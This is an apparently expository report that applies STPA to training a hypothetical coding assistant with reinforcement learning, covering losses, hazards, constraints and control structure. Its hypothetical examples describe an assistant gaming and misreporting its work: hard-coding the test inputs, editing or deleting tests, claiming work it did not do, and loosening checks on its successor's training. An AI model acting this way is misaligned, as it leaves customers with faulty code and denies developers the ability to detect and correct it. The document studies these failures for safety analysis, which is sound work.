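# Modeling the AI training pipeline as a control loop in STPA

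## What STPA is and how a language model is trained

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out in advance how a system could cause harm. Engineers use it widely in aviation, defence and the car industry, and researchers have recently started to apply it to frontier AI systems, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes. Older methods focus mainly on parts that might break, while STPA also covers ways the people and programs in charge of a process might control it badly.

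People and programs steer the training of a language model. Developers choose data and scoring rules, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and the developers then test the result. Two ways this steering goes wrong are reward hacking and goal misgeneralization. Whether STPA helps explain either one depends on details of the method and the training, so this section begins with the theory of accidents on which STPA is based.

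### Accidents as a control problem

That theory is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Leveson (2004) began by observing that most accident models treat an accident as a chain of events. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) gives a typical example in which moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank ruptures under pressure, and fragments injure people nearby. An engineer prevents the injury by breaking the chain somewhere, for example with thicker metal or a barrier around the tank. Leveson (2004) grants that such models work well for physical failures in fairly simple systems.

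They work less well for software, which doesn't corrode. Leveson (2026) points out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that software leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended but that behaviour is unsafe in the surrounding system. Usually the developers made a wrong assumption about how the system operates or didn't handle one of its states.

In STAMP, a loss occurs when a system's controls fail to enforce its safety constraints, such as "the pressure in the reactor must stay below this value" or "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart". A broken valve can still violate a constraint, so the theory keeps all the causes recognized by older theories and adds others, such as bad requirements, confused operators and managers who never hear about a problem. Leveson also defines risk by how effectively the controls enforce the constraints, whereas the usual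 definition combines the probability of failures with their severity.

STAMP is only a set of assumptions about why accidents happen, with no procedure attached. STPA is a procedure built on those assumptions.

### The control loop

Both rely on the feedback control loop, the same diagram that engineers draw for a thermostat or an autopilot. A controller sits at the top and a controlled process at the bottom. The controller issues control actions, and an actuator carries them out. A sensor measures the process and sends feedback up to the controller. The controller contains a process model, which is its current set of beliefs about the process, and a control algorithm, which is the rule that picks a control action given those beliefs.

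"Believes" is a technical term here that applies to both people and machines. It means an actual belief for a pilot and the values of some stored variables for software.

Control loops form a hierarchy. Air traffic control is above the flight crew, the crew is above the aircraft's automation, and the automation is above the engines and brakes. The crew is therefore both a controller of the automation and a process controlled by air traffic control. Leveson and Thomas warn that a downward arrow in a diagram of such a hierarchy doesn't mean the level below will obey. They also distinguish control from influence. A high temperature reading can cause a controller to switch on a fan, but the thermometer isn't controlling anything, because control in this sense involves making decisions in pursuit of a goal and usually some authority over the level below.

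A 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, shows how a control loop can go wrong while its parts work. Operators were restarting the plant after a maintenance stop and warming the reactors with a liquid, ethylbenzene. The liquid reacted with the catalyst pellets in the reactor, which gave off gas and raised the pressure. An automatic protection system then closed the gas outlet. It was designed to do this to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off gas, but it also trapped the gas. The relief devices could not keep up, and the reactor exploded. In Leveson's analysis, all the equipment, including the physical safety controls, worked as designed until the vessels gave way.

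The problem was that people had incomplete or outdated information about the reactor. It had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots. The operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, and added heat. Everyone, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this to be true, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the test, so a process model that was once correct had become outdated.

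STAMP's distinction between a failure and a bad design matters in practice, because an inspector who checked each valve and relief device at Moerdijk against its specification would have passed them all. The distinction is partly a matter of wording, since a bad design can also be called a failure by its designers.

### Four steps, followed through an aircraft brake

Leveson and Thomas teach STPA with the example of an aircraft's autobrake. Before landing, the flight crew can arm the brake control unit, a computer that applies the wheel brakes automatically once the aircraft is on the ground.

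The analysis starts with losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the stakeholders find unacceptable, not only a death. For a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers, Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, counts unrelieved pain as a loss. For the aircraft, the losses include injury to people and damage to the aircraft. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. One example is "The aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground", and a narrower version is "deceleration is insufficient upon landing". Bad weather doesn't count as a hazard because designers can't control it. "Aircraft in flight" doesn't count either, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful. A safety constraint restates a hazard as a requirement, such as that the aircraft must slow down at no less than a certain rate, starting within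 a certain number of seconds of landing.

Next the analyst draws the control structure, the hierarchy of loops that has to enforce this constraint. The crew decides how braking will happen and arms the autobrake, the control unit sends the brake command, and the brakes slow the wheels. Each controller needs feedback that gives it the information required for its responsibilities. To brake on landing, the control unit needs a signal that the aircraft has landed, which switches that respond to weight on the wheels can supply. Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller that has the authority to act but no information on which to base the decision.

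The third step is to list unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas hold that a control action can be unsafe in only four ways.

| Way of being unsafe | Autobrake example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The control unit sends no brake command during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The control unit sends the brake command during a normal takeoff |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The control unit sends the brake command too many seconds after touchdown |
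| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The control unit stops braking before the aircraft is down to taxiing speed |

Every entry names a context, because whether a brake command is safe depends on the circumstances. The context has to be the actual conditions ("during a normal takeoff"), not a belief about them ("when the unit wrongly registers a landing"), since wrong beliefs are causes and belong to the next step. The analyst keeps an entry on the list even when a backup exists, because STPA considers the worst case, in which the backup also fails.

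The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about. These explanations are called loss scenarios, and many of them run through the process model. Leveson and Thomas give four ways for feedback to leave a controller with a false picture:

- the feedback is incorrect
- the feedback is correct, but the controller misinterprets or ignores it
- the feedback arrives late, or never
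- the design never included the necessary feedback at all

The autobrake's control unit can misinterpret an accurate sensor reading. The unit pulses the brakes to prevent a skid, and the wheel-speed signal may briefly reach zero during the pulsing. If the unit's software takes zero wheel speed to mean that the aircraft has stopped, it will withhold the brake command while the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

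Other loss scenarios explain why a safe control action might have no effect. For example, the unit sends the brake command on time and the brakes engage, but the aircraft keeps sliding because the runway is wet.

The analyst uses these results to write requirements, for example that the autobrake must send its command within a set time after touchdown. If a scenario has revealed an unlisted hazard, the analyst also revises the earlier steps.

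The handbook describes a real accident similar to these scenarios. Thrust reversers on an aircraft's engines slow it after landing but are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until it detects signs of a landing, such as weight on the wheels and spinning wheels. One aircraft landed on a very wet runway, where its wheels skimmed over the water and the signs did not appear. The software worked as designed and kept the pilots from switching on the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

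(In AI safety the word "control" has another use as well. "AI control" is a research programme, associated with the nonprofit Redwood Research, on how to get useful work out of a model safely even if the model is actively working against the safeguards around it. Control in STPA is a much broader notion and assumes no adversary. A manager who sets priorities exercises it, and so does a valve controller.)

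### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups the stages of training into pretraining and post-training.

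In pretraining, the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have made the correct tokens more probable, then moves all the weights a little in those directions. This adjustment is called a gradient update, and training consists of a great many of them. Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing almost any kind of text. When given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, as if writing an exam sheet.

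Supervised fine-tuning comes next and applies the same kind of update using a smaller, chosen dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general-purpose model that developers train further on radiological images. For a chat assistant, the dataset consists of conversations in which the assistant replies as the developers want. The method is limited because somebody has to produce those replies first.

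Reinforcement learning gets around this. The model produces its own outputs, a grader of some kind scores them, and gradient updates make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions in a given situation. Here the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. The score is called the reward, though in the mechanism it is just a number that the training software uses to compute the update. When an output scores well, the update strengthens whatever in the weights made that output more likely, without recording why it scored well.

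The stages of reinforcement learning differ in where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes ultimately from people. Raters compare two or more answers to the same request and say which they prefer. Training needs far more scores than raters could give, so developers commonly use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which estimates as a number how much a rater would like a given answer to a request. They then train the policy using the reward model's scores. These scores are two steps removed from what the developers want, because the reward model estimates the raters' preferences, which are themselves a proxy for what is actually good.

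For some tasks, a program can check the model's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and gives mathematics and code generation as its typical uses. A script compares the model's final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of automated tests, and the result becomes the reward. Automatic checks are inexpensive, and unlike human ratings, their results aren't affected by fatigue or flattery. But they check only what someone wrote them to check, so code can pass every test and still be wrong on an input that none of the tests cover.

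Around these stages runs a slower loop with people in it. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

The two fields use the word "feedback" differently. In descriptions of reinforcement learning, it often means the reward, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains rewarding a model as "providing positive feedback". In STPA, feedback is information about the state of a process that goes up to its controller. Test results that show developers how a model behaves are feedback in the STPA sense, but rewarding an output is not, because it changes the model.

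### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the designers of the scoring did not intend and would reject. Suppose a father wants his daughter to eat her vegetables and pays her a coin for every empty plate. She gives the vegetables to the dog and gets the coin, which he would not have paid if he had looked under the table. The scheme looked sensible because an empty plate normally means that she ate the vegetables, but the coin gave her a reason to empty the plate without eating them.

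A system shows goal misgeneralization when it competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions, even though the feedback it received in training was correct. Suppose a trainee waiter works in a restaurant where the most expensive dish is also the one guests enjoy most. His manager wants guests to be happy, so she praises him whenever he recommends a dish that the guest loves, and she never misjudges this. Recommending the most expensive dish would earn him exactly the same praise as recommending the one guests will enjoy most, and he learns to recommend the most expensive. When he is sent to another branch, where the most expensive dish is mediocre, he keeps recommending it just as skillfully.

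The waiter's skill is essential to the example, because if he had been too nervous in the new branch to recommend anything, that would be an ordinary loss of competence. For a language model, "goal" means whatever outcome its behaviour reliably brings about in a range of situations, whether or not the model wants anything.

In reward hacking the score is wrong, while in goal misgeneralization the score is right but doesn't determine which goal the model learns. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether retraining with a perfect grader would change the result. A father who saw every mouthful would pay no coins for feeding the dog. The waiter already had a perfect manager, so a perfect grader would change nothing for him. More evenings of the same kind would not have helped him, because he needed one when the most expensive dish was a poor choice.

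No part has to break in either case. The updates raise the probability of high-scoring outputs, as they should, and the graders apply the rules they have. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that an AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to hazards. Leveson devised STAMP for this type of accident. STPA can treat a model's weights as the controlled process even though they are only data. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) explicitly allows a controlled process to be non-physical and gives the virtual map in Google Maps as an example.

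However, STPA's terms can fit a training failure without explaining it. For example, if a coding assistant trained on human preferences and automated tests comes to write code that passes the tests without doing the job, an analyst can say that the tests gave inadequate feedback. If the developers find out only after release, the analyst can also say that control was delayed. Both statements sound right, but they would sound right about almost any training run that ended badly. The question is whether "inadequate feedback" and "delayed control" describe how reward hacking and goal misgeneralization arise in enough detail to identify a missing measurement or a late decision that somebody could correct, or only rename the two problems. Goal misgeneralization looks like the harder test because its training feedback is correct by definition.

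## Setting the boundary, the losses and the hazards

An STPA is always an analysis of a specific system, which from here on is the training of a coding assistant at a software company. The company and the assistant are invented, but the training techniques are common.

The assistant works inside a customer's repository, the folder that holds a program's files. When the customer asks for a change, the assistant edits the files, runs the program's tests and writes a short summary of what it did. The company builds the assistant by fine-tuning a base model on example sessions and then applying reinforcement learning with two graders. One is a reward model trained on human raters' comparisons. The other is a set of unit tests, short programs that each run one piece of code on a chosen input and check the output. The training software adds the two scores to get the reward. It regularly saves a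 checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point in training, and the developers evaluate some checkpoints before choosing one to release.

The assistant can change the test files because they are in the repository it edits. In training, the tests never contradict the request, but they don't always check everything in it. After release, the company's own engineers also use the assistant, including to work on the software that trains its next version.

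### Where the system ends

The analyst has to decide what belongs to the system before naming hazards. The *STPA Handbook* recommends including the parts that the designers have some control over. For a nuclear power station, the reactor is inside the boundary and the wind is outside.

For the coding assistant, the analyst could draw the boundary around the model alone, the training process or the whole company.

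If the boundary encloses only the model, the system is a set of weights and the program that runs them. An analyst can then record that the assistant tampers with tests, but not that the company left the tests within the assistant's reach. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, rejected this boundary because developers control a model's data and design but not what it learns. They applied STPA to a program that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning algorithm that doses insulin, and text-to-image generators that artists use for storyboards. For each case they drew three boundaries around stages of development and use, such as data collection, and made one control diagram per boundary, nine in all. This work produced a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

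A boundary around the training process includes the tasks, the graders, the software that updates the weights, the developers who choose all of these, the evaluations, the decision to release and any later corrections. This report uses that boundary for the coding assistant because it covers problems in training such as a missing measurement or a late decision. It leaves out the sources of pressure on the developers. If the sales department sets the release date, or a tight budget limits each rater to two minutes per comparison, the analyst can note the date and the budget but has to treat them as fixed and can't propose changing them.

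A boundary around the whole company would make those decisions part of the system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* uses this boundary for a coding agent that a generic AI developer deploys internally. This produced findings about the organisation that an analysis of the weights would miss: published safety frameworks describe actions such as pausing or restricting a model without assigning anyone to carry them out, interventions can come too late, and small exceptions to the rules can weaken several safeguards at once. But the analysts had to keep their diagram very coarse to make it manageable, and its main controlled process is the company's codebase. The diagram does not cover how the agent acquired its dispositions in training.

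The choice of boundary depends on the question being analyzed, and two competent analysts might choose differently. This is acceptable as long as they record their choice, because readers can then see which causes the analysis could not have found.

### How close earlier analyses come

Most STPA work on learning systems starts after training is over. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers, and all but two modelled only the system in operation. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* also covers only the operating phase of one simple type of control loop. It leaves out AI systems that modify their own training and explicitly doesn't try to address alignment.

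In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) also start with a trained policy, one that flies a simulated delivery drone, but they use what they find to change the training. They test the drone in worsening conditions and look for the reasons behind unsafe actions. In a test of flying around a tree, it succeeded every time in still air but only 55 percent of the time in a wind of 9 metres per second, so they added windy stages to the training. The drone's trouble in the wind was a loss of competence, though, not goal misgeneralization.

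Qi and colleagues come closest to analyzing training itself. DeepSTPA, their extension of STPA, adds control loops for preparing the training environment, training the model and evaluating it. They demonstrate it on an automatic emergency brake that uses reinforcement learning. One of their unsafe control actions is "Incomplete reward function design", in which a developer forgets a secondary goal for the brake. Such an omission can cause reward hacking. However, Qi and colleagues treat it as a human error that leads to poor performance, whereas a model that hacks its reward performs very well by the only measure in use.

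The same gap appears in PHASE. One of the hazards it lists for the sepsis warning is "The system creates a model or output that does not meet performance requirements", but a coding assistant that rigs its tests appears to meet the requirements. PHASE was also not designed around agents, and Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that none of their three cases involves one. Their most relevant finding is a type of loss scenario that they consider unique to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than the safeguards change.

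*Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) analyses software at the Aerospace Corporation that reads managers' weekly reports and flags risks that could affect several customers. The study produced 155 loss scenarios and more than a hundred proposed remedies. One of its 13 control structures is a small training loop: a developer sets tuning criteria, receives training results, and compares the achieved false-alarm rate with the required rate. This feedback doesn't show the developer how the model achieved that rate.

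*Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) describes a mismatch between a measure and its purpose. It examines the scores that many US states use to estimate a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs. The programmes that use these scores exist to prevent addiction and overdose deaths, but the scores target drug diversion, meaning illegal distribution or use other than as prescribed. The paper concludes that reducing diversion might cause deaths instead of preventing them. In this case people chose a poor proxy, and the model worked as specified. The paper doesn't consider what else a model might learn from a proxy, or from a good measure.

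*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* also cites Ayvali (2025), but only as a demonstration of STPA on AI systems. No published STPA appears to treat a learned disposition as the hazard and follow it through all four steps. The losses and hazards below therefore have no precedent, and their wording needs checking.

### Two losses

To find losses, the handbook's advice is to list the stakeholders, ask what each of them values and turn each value into a loss. People who depend on a customer's software don't want it to hurt or cheat them. The developers, and arguably everybody else, want to be able to fix the assistant if it turns out badly. This gives two losses:

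- **L-1:** The released model's actions harm people.
- **L-2:** The developers lose the ability to correct the model.

L-1 falls largely on people outside the company. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* separates losses to the developer from losses to society, on the grounds that mixing them blurs the boundary and makes the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements. The handbook, however, allows a loss to involve surroundings that the designers don't control, as long as the hazards stay inside the boundary. For a released coding assistant, it would be odd to leave out losses to users.

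L-2 resembles a loss in that study, the loss of human control over the developer's own infrastructure or codebase. Whether it is a loss at all is disputed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* attributes to Gomez (2025) the view that losing control of an AI system is a harm in itself. The more common view is that it is a hazardous state that may lead to harm, and an analyst who holds that view would move L-2 to the list of hazards and link it to L-1. If L-2 remains a loss, having an assistant that nobody can correct counts as an accident even if the assistant happens to behave well, and the analysis has to explain how that situation arose.

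The handbook calls for analysts to document the losses they leave out. This list omits many, including theft of the weights, lost revenue, the kinds of loss that Rismani and colleagues identified for the storyboard generators (such as loss of creativity and diversity), and the loss that occurs when the assistant is not useful.

### Two hazards

The hazards correspond to reward hacking and goal misgeneralization. The brackets show which losses each can lead to.

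- **H-1:** The model being trained or released gets high scores by means its developers would reject. [L-1, L-2]
- **H-2:** The released model competently pursues an unintended goal in conditions that training did not cover. [L-1, L-2]

A payroll program can illustrate both. For H-1, suppose a customer asks for a function that calculates overtime pay, and the repository's tests check it on five inputs. The assistant writes code that recognizes those five inputs and returns the expected figures, but gets other cases wrong. All the tests pass, and the customer underpays its employees.

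For H-2, suppose the customer asks to raise overtime pay from 1.25 to 1.5 times the normal rate, but an old test still expects 1.25. The assistant makes the change, sees the test fail and reworks the code until the old rate is back and every test passes. In training, passing the tests and doing what the customer asked always went together on tasks like this one, and the scores were correct. Here the old test conflicts with the request, and the assistant skilfully makes the tests pass instead of raising the rate.

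Either hazard could lead to L-2 because the company's engineers use the assistant on their own training software. An assistant disposed to get tests to pass might loosen the checks that would have exposed the same disposition in its successor.

Both hazards must meet the handbook's three criteria: each must be a system state, lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and be something to prevent.

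H-1 and H-2 don't quite meet the first criterion, because a hazard should refer to the system as a whole and the model is only one part of the training process. However, the handbook's own hazards name aircraft, which are also parts of a larger system of crews and controllers. A stricter wording would be "the training process produces a model that gets high scores by means its developers would reject". The shorter wording is harmless as long as nobody takes it to mean that the cause must be in the model.

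A hazard can meet the second criterion without ending in a loss. A chemical plant may release toxic gas that the wind carries safely away. In one set of Senczyszyn and colleagues' tests, the drone came closer to a tree than the permitted 0.25 metres but still completed every flight. For the released assistant, a bad enough environment could be a customer who installs its code without reading it. A model still in training is a harder case, because it can't harm customers unless the company releases it, and the release decision is inside the system. H-1 covers such a model only if the analyst assumes that the later checks fail. STPA makes similar worst-case assumptions about backups, and including the model in training lets the developers treat the hazard as present while it is still easy to fix.

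The third criterion excludes states that the system needs for its normal work, like "aircraft in flight". "The model gets high scores" would fail because high scores are the point of the training. "The released model meets conditions that training did not cover" would also fail, since every useful model meets such conditions. Each hazard is preventable because the rest of its wording adds a condition about the means or the goal.

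Unfortunately, that half breaks the handbook's rule that hazards should not contain words such as "unsafe" or "unintended", since these words assume a definition of safety that the hazard is supposed to supply. H-2 contains "unintended", and "would reject" in H-1 is nearly as bad. A developer can't tell from either phrase whether a particular piece of code counts as a hazard.

The handbook allows analysts to refine a hazard into sub-hazards, which solves part of the problem. Analysts can split H-1 into "the assistant writes code that gives correct results only for the tests' inputs", "the assistant changes or deletes a test to make it pass" and "the assistant's summary claims work that it did not do", which are specific enough to check. This works less well for H-2, because analysts can list only the wrong goals that somebody has thought of. It is better to state the right goal, so that "unintended"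 means any goal other than making the program do what the customer asked. That definition is still open to argument, but the company has at least written down what it intended.

### Whether a disposition is a system state

H-2 describes a disposition, a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and so does H-1 once the model has learned to cheat regularly. Nobody can determine a checkpoint's dispositions by inspecting its weights, whereas a sensor or an observer can register most of the hazards in *RL-STPA*, such as the distance to a tree. A reader could fairly doubt that a disposition is a system state.

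The handbook's examples suggest that a disposition can count as a system state. One of its hazards is "Aircraft airframe integrity is lost", and integrity is a disposition to hold together under the loads of flight. A damaged wing is weak even while the aircraft is parked, though engineers can't read its strength directly and have to infer it from inspections and load tests. Similarly, the assistant that would restore the old overtime rate has that tendency before any customer asks about overtime. The tendency depends on the model's weights, which are as definite a physical state as a crack in a wing.

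The alternative is to count only behaviour as a hazard, so that the hazard begins when the assistant restores the old rate. Behaviour is easier to observe, but this starting point is too late for an analysis of training. By then the developers have released the model, and the state they could have prevented has existed for months.

The comparison with a wing is imperfect because engineers have well-tested theories relating the length of a crack to the load at which the metal will fail, while developers have nothing as dependable for relating weights to behaviour. The teams that Rismani and colleagues spoke to described limited visibility into what their models had learned and limited control over it. Under the handbook, hazards should also refer to factors that designers can control or manage. Developers have some control over dispositions, since they can change the tasks and the graders,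 train again or decline to release. This control is indirect and not very precise, but the handbook's standard for what goes inside the boundary is "some control".

Almost every model will do something bad in response to some input, even if only a strange one. If one such input is enough for H-2, almost every model is always in the hazardous state, and the hazard no longer separates a good training run from a bad one. The hazard therefore needs limits, just as minimum separation needs a distance. For the coding assistant, these could be a description of the repositories in which customers are likely to use it and a maximum rate at which it may put passing a test ahead of doing what the customer asked. The company has to judge where to set both limits, and it can get them wrong. Even a rare tendency may matter a great deal if its consequences are severe.

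### Why "the evaluations miss it" is a cause

Someone at the company will probably suggest "the evaluations miss the problem" as a third hazard. This sounds reasonable, because the company would presumably not have released the assistant if the evaluations had caught its behaviour.

The handbook classes "brake failure not annunciated" as a potential cause of a hazard, and a missed evaluation result is also a potential cause. If the assistant has no harmful disposition, weak evaluations have nothing to miss and harm nobody in any environment. If it does have one, good evaluations don't remove it from the checkpoint. The missed result belongs in step 4, where it helps explain why the developers released a model they should have held back.

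Listing "evaluations miss the problem" as a hazard would distort the rest of the analysis. The matching constraint would be that evaluations must not miss the problem, and the obvious response would be to write more of them. The analyst might then overlook other causes, such as editable test files that made cheating easy, or a manager who released the model to meet a deadline even though the evaluations had caught the problem.

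Crombie and Byrne's list of hazards mixes conditions of the whole system with their possible causes. "NLP system overlooks important ER" (enterprise risk) is a condition of the whole system, while "Backdoor malware in open-source NLP models" and a hazard about flawed model logic are possible causes of an overlooked risk. The constraint they give for the flawed logic is a periodic review by the chief engineer's office, a particular remedy chosen before the analysis has looked for other ways the system could overlook a risk.

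The line between a hazard and its causes is not always clear. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes the hazard that safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. This resembles "the evaluations miss it", but it describes a relation between the model and everything around it. If the system boundary is drawn around the whole company, that relation is a condition of the system, so it can be a hazard. A weak evaluation is only one way for the mismatch to arise.

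### The constraints

Each hazard becomes a safety constraint when the analyst inverts it. The handbook also recommends a second form, which starts from the assumption that the hazard has occurred and requires somebody to limit the damage. For the coding assistant, the constraints are:

- **SC-1:** The model must get its scores only by means its developers would accept, both in training and after release. [H-1]
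- **SC-2:** The released model must not pursue any goal other than the intended one in conditions that training did not cover. [H-2]
- **SC-3:** If the model gets high scores by means its developers would reject, they must detect this and correct the model before its actions harm anyone. [H-1]
- **SC-4:** If the released model pursues an unintended goal, the developers must detect this and correct or withdraw it in time to prevent or limit the harm. [H-2]

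An assistant that refused every request would satisfy all four constraints, because the list of losses leaves out uselessness. A real company would add that loss back, along with a constraint that the assistant must do its job. The handbook's equivalent is "loss of mission", which an aircraft would incur if it never took off.

None of the constraints includes a remedy such as hiding the test files, hiring more raters or adding evaluations, because the analyst has not yet worked out how the hazards could arise. SC-3 and SC-4 require the developers to notice something and act on it in time, so meeting them depends on who controls whom in the training run and what information reaches each controller.

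## Drawing the control structure of a training run

Leveson and Thomas suggest deriving the control structure from the safety constraints. The analyst first asks what each person or program must do for the constraints to hold, and which control actions that requires. The analyst then identifies what each controller must know to choose those actions well, and finally what feedback could supply that knowledge.

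The diagram shows functional relationships rather than physical connections, so a command is drawn the same way whether someone sends it by email, sets it in a configuration file or gives it in a meeting. A higher position in the diagram indicates greater authority.

### Five levels and eight control actions

The control structure for training the coding assistant needs five levels. The release authority, the person or committee that decides whether a checkpoint goes to customers, is at the top. In a small company, the people who train the model may also make this decision, but the analyst still draws a separate box because it is a separate responsibility. The training team is at the second level and chooses the tasks, the graders and the settings of the run. The graders are at the third level and include the human raters, the reward model and the unit tests. The optimizer, the part of the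 training software that turns scores into gradient updates, is at the fourth. The model is at the bottom, as the controlled process.

| | Control action | Who or what issues it | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-1 | Set the grading rules | Training team | Graders |
| CA-2 | Label outputs to train the reward model | Human raters | Reward model |
| CA-3 | Score an output | Reward model, unit tests | Optimizer, and through it the model |
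| CA-4 | Apply a gradient update | Optimizer | Model |
| CA-5 | Set the learning rate and KL penalty | Training team | Optimizer |
| CA-6 | Refresh the reward model | Training team | Reward model |
| CA-7 | Halt or roll back the run | Training team | Optimizer and model |
| CA-8 | Promote a checkpoint | Release authority | Model |

CA-1 covers the raters' instructions, the unit tests and the rule for combining the two scores. In CA-5, the learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights, and the KL penalty discourages movement away from a reference model, usually a copy saved before reinforcement learning began. CA-6 is needed because the model's outputs change during training. The team has raters compare some recent outputs and retrains the reward model on the results, so that its scores aren't based only on earlier kinds of output.

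Some arrows skip a level. For example, the team sets the optimizer's learning rate without going through the graders. The handbook allows this and gives the example of pilots who bypass the automation and brake by hand.

The reward model and the unit tests work in parallel, and neither receives the other's score. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers arranged like this can send conflicting commands that nobody notices. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1. In one session, the assistant fails the tests and admits it in a clear summary. The tests give it 0 and the reward model gives it 0.9. In another, it scores 1 on the tests with code that works only on the test inputs, and the reward model gives its clumsy summary 0.5. The optimizer receives only the totals, 0.9 and 1.5, which don't show that the graders disagreed.

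Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, built a real pipeline with most of these parts. They trained five small language models on three collections of text, fifteen runs in all. Their optimizer adjusts the weights to raise this quantity:

J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer and r is the reward model's score, averaged over many answers. KL measures how far the current model's probabilities, π, have moved from those of the reference model, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. In this project, a script produced the comparisons without any human raters. It paired a good continuation of a text with a damaged one, such as one that stopped mid-sentence or had its sentences shuffled. The script goes in the raters' box in the diagram because it performs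 the same function.

Haque and colleagues also automated part of CA-7. Their software saves the weights during training and restores the saved copy if an update produces an infinite or not-a-number value. This protects against numerical failures. If a coding assistant learned to rig its tests, training would still produce ordinary numbers, so the rollback would not trigger and someone on the training team would have to decide to stop the run.

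### The information coming up

Information about the model's behaviour comes back up through five channels:

- outputs, meaning the edited files, the test results and the summary, which reach the graders after every training session
- training curves, which show the team how numbers such as the average reward and the distance from the reference model change during the run
- held-out evaluations, in which the team tests a checkpoint on tasks that it kept out of training
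- transcript reading, in which a person goes through the full record of a session, including the commands the assistant ran along the way
- user reports, which arrive only after release

The handbook advises against labelling an arrow just "feedback" or "status". Naming the information lets analysts compare it with what each controller has to know. Before the team can use CA-7 to halt a run because the assistant has started cheating, it must know that the assistant is cheating. The average reward doesn't show this, because it rises whether the assistant is getting better at programming or at fooling the tests, so a team that looks only at curves can't tell when to stop the run. A programmer who reads the transcripts can see code that checks for five particular inputs.

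CA-8 has a similar problem. SC-2 concerns conditions that training did not cover, but the team may have drawn the held-out tasks from the same collection as the training tasks. In that case the tests never contradict the customer's request in either set, and a good evaluation result is little evidence of how the model will behave in a repository where they do. If the release authority also sees the results only in a summary by the training team, every channel to the top of the diagram passes through the team whose work the release authority is supposed to check.

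### Why a reward is part of a command

Descriptions of training often make it hard to see which way an arrow should point in the control structure. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) likens reinforcement learning from human feedback to a control loop in which the learning algorithm is the controller, the language model is what it controls, and people's feedback is the signal. In the STPA diagram, that signal is an arrow going down, though a safety engineer would naturally draw something called "human feedback" going up.

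A score is a control action, like a brake command, because it leads to a change in the process below. The model's output is the feedback that informs the levels above about the model. The score also meets the handbook's criteria for control, since the graders apply a rule that somebody chose for a purpose, and the model has no authority over the score.

Reward is usually called feedback, and with good reason. Textbooks on reinforcement learning treat the learning system as the controller and its surroundings as the controlled process, so both observations and rewards return to the controller as feedback. This model suits a drone learning to fly, and it also suits the coding assistant within a single session. There, the assistant controls the repository, its edits are control actions, and the test results are feedback. If a test fails, the assistant can read the error message and try something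 else. After the session, the training software runs the same tests again and turns the result into a reward. The assistant typically never reads that number, and the optimizer uses it to change the weights. The same tests therefore supply feedback in the loop around the repository and a control action in the loop around the model.

Leveson and Thomas say that confusing control actions with feedback usually makes little difference to the final results, because analysts find in a later step what they missed in an earlier one. Suppose an analyst draws the score that the tests send to the optimizer as feedback rather than as a control action. Step 3 will then not include "the tests give full marks to code that works only on their inputs" as an unsafe control action. But in step 4 the analyst asks how the optimizer could receive incorrect feedback, and finds the same problem.

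The mistake is more serious if the analyst draws the reward as feedback to the model and treats the loop as complete. Every box then has an arrow labelled "feedback", so the analyst finds nothing when checking for missing feedback, and nobody asks who reads the transcripts. The analyst may also recommend more frequent or more detailed rewards to improve the feedback. These would give the graders more influence on the model without giving the developers any more information about it.

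### One reward model, two loops

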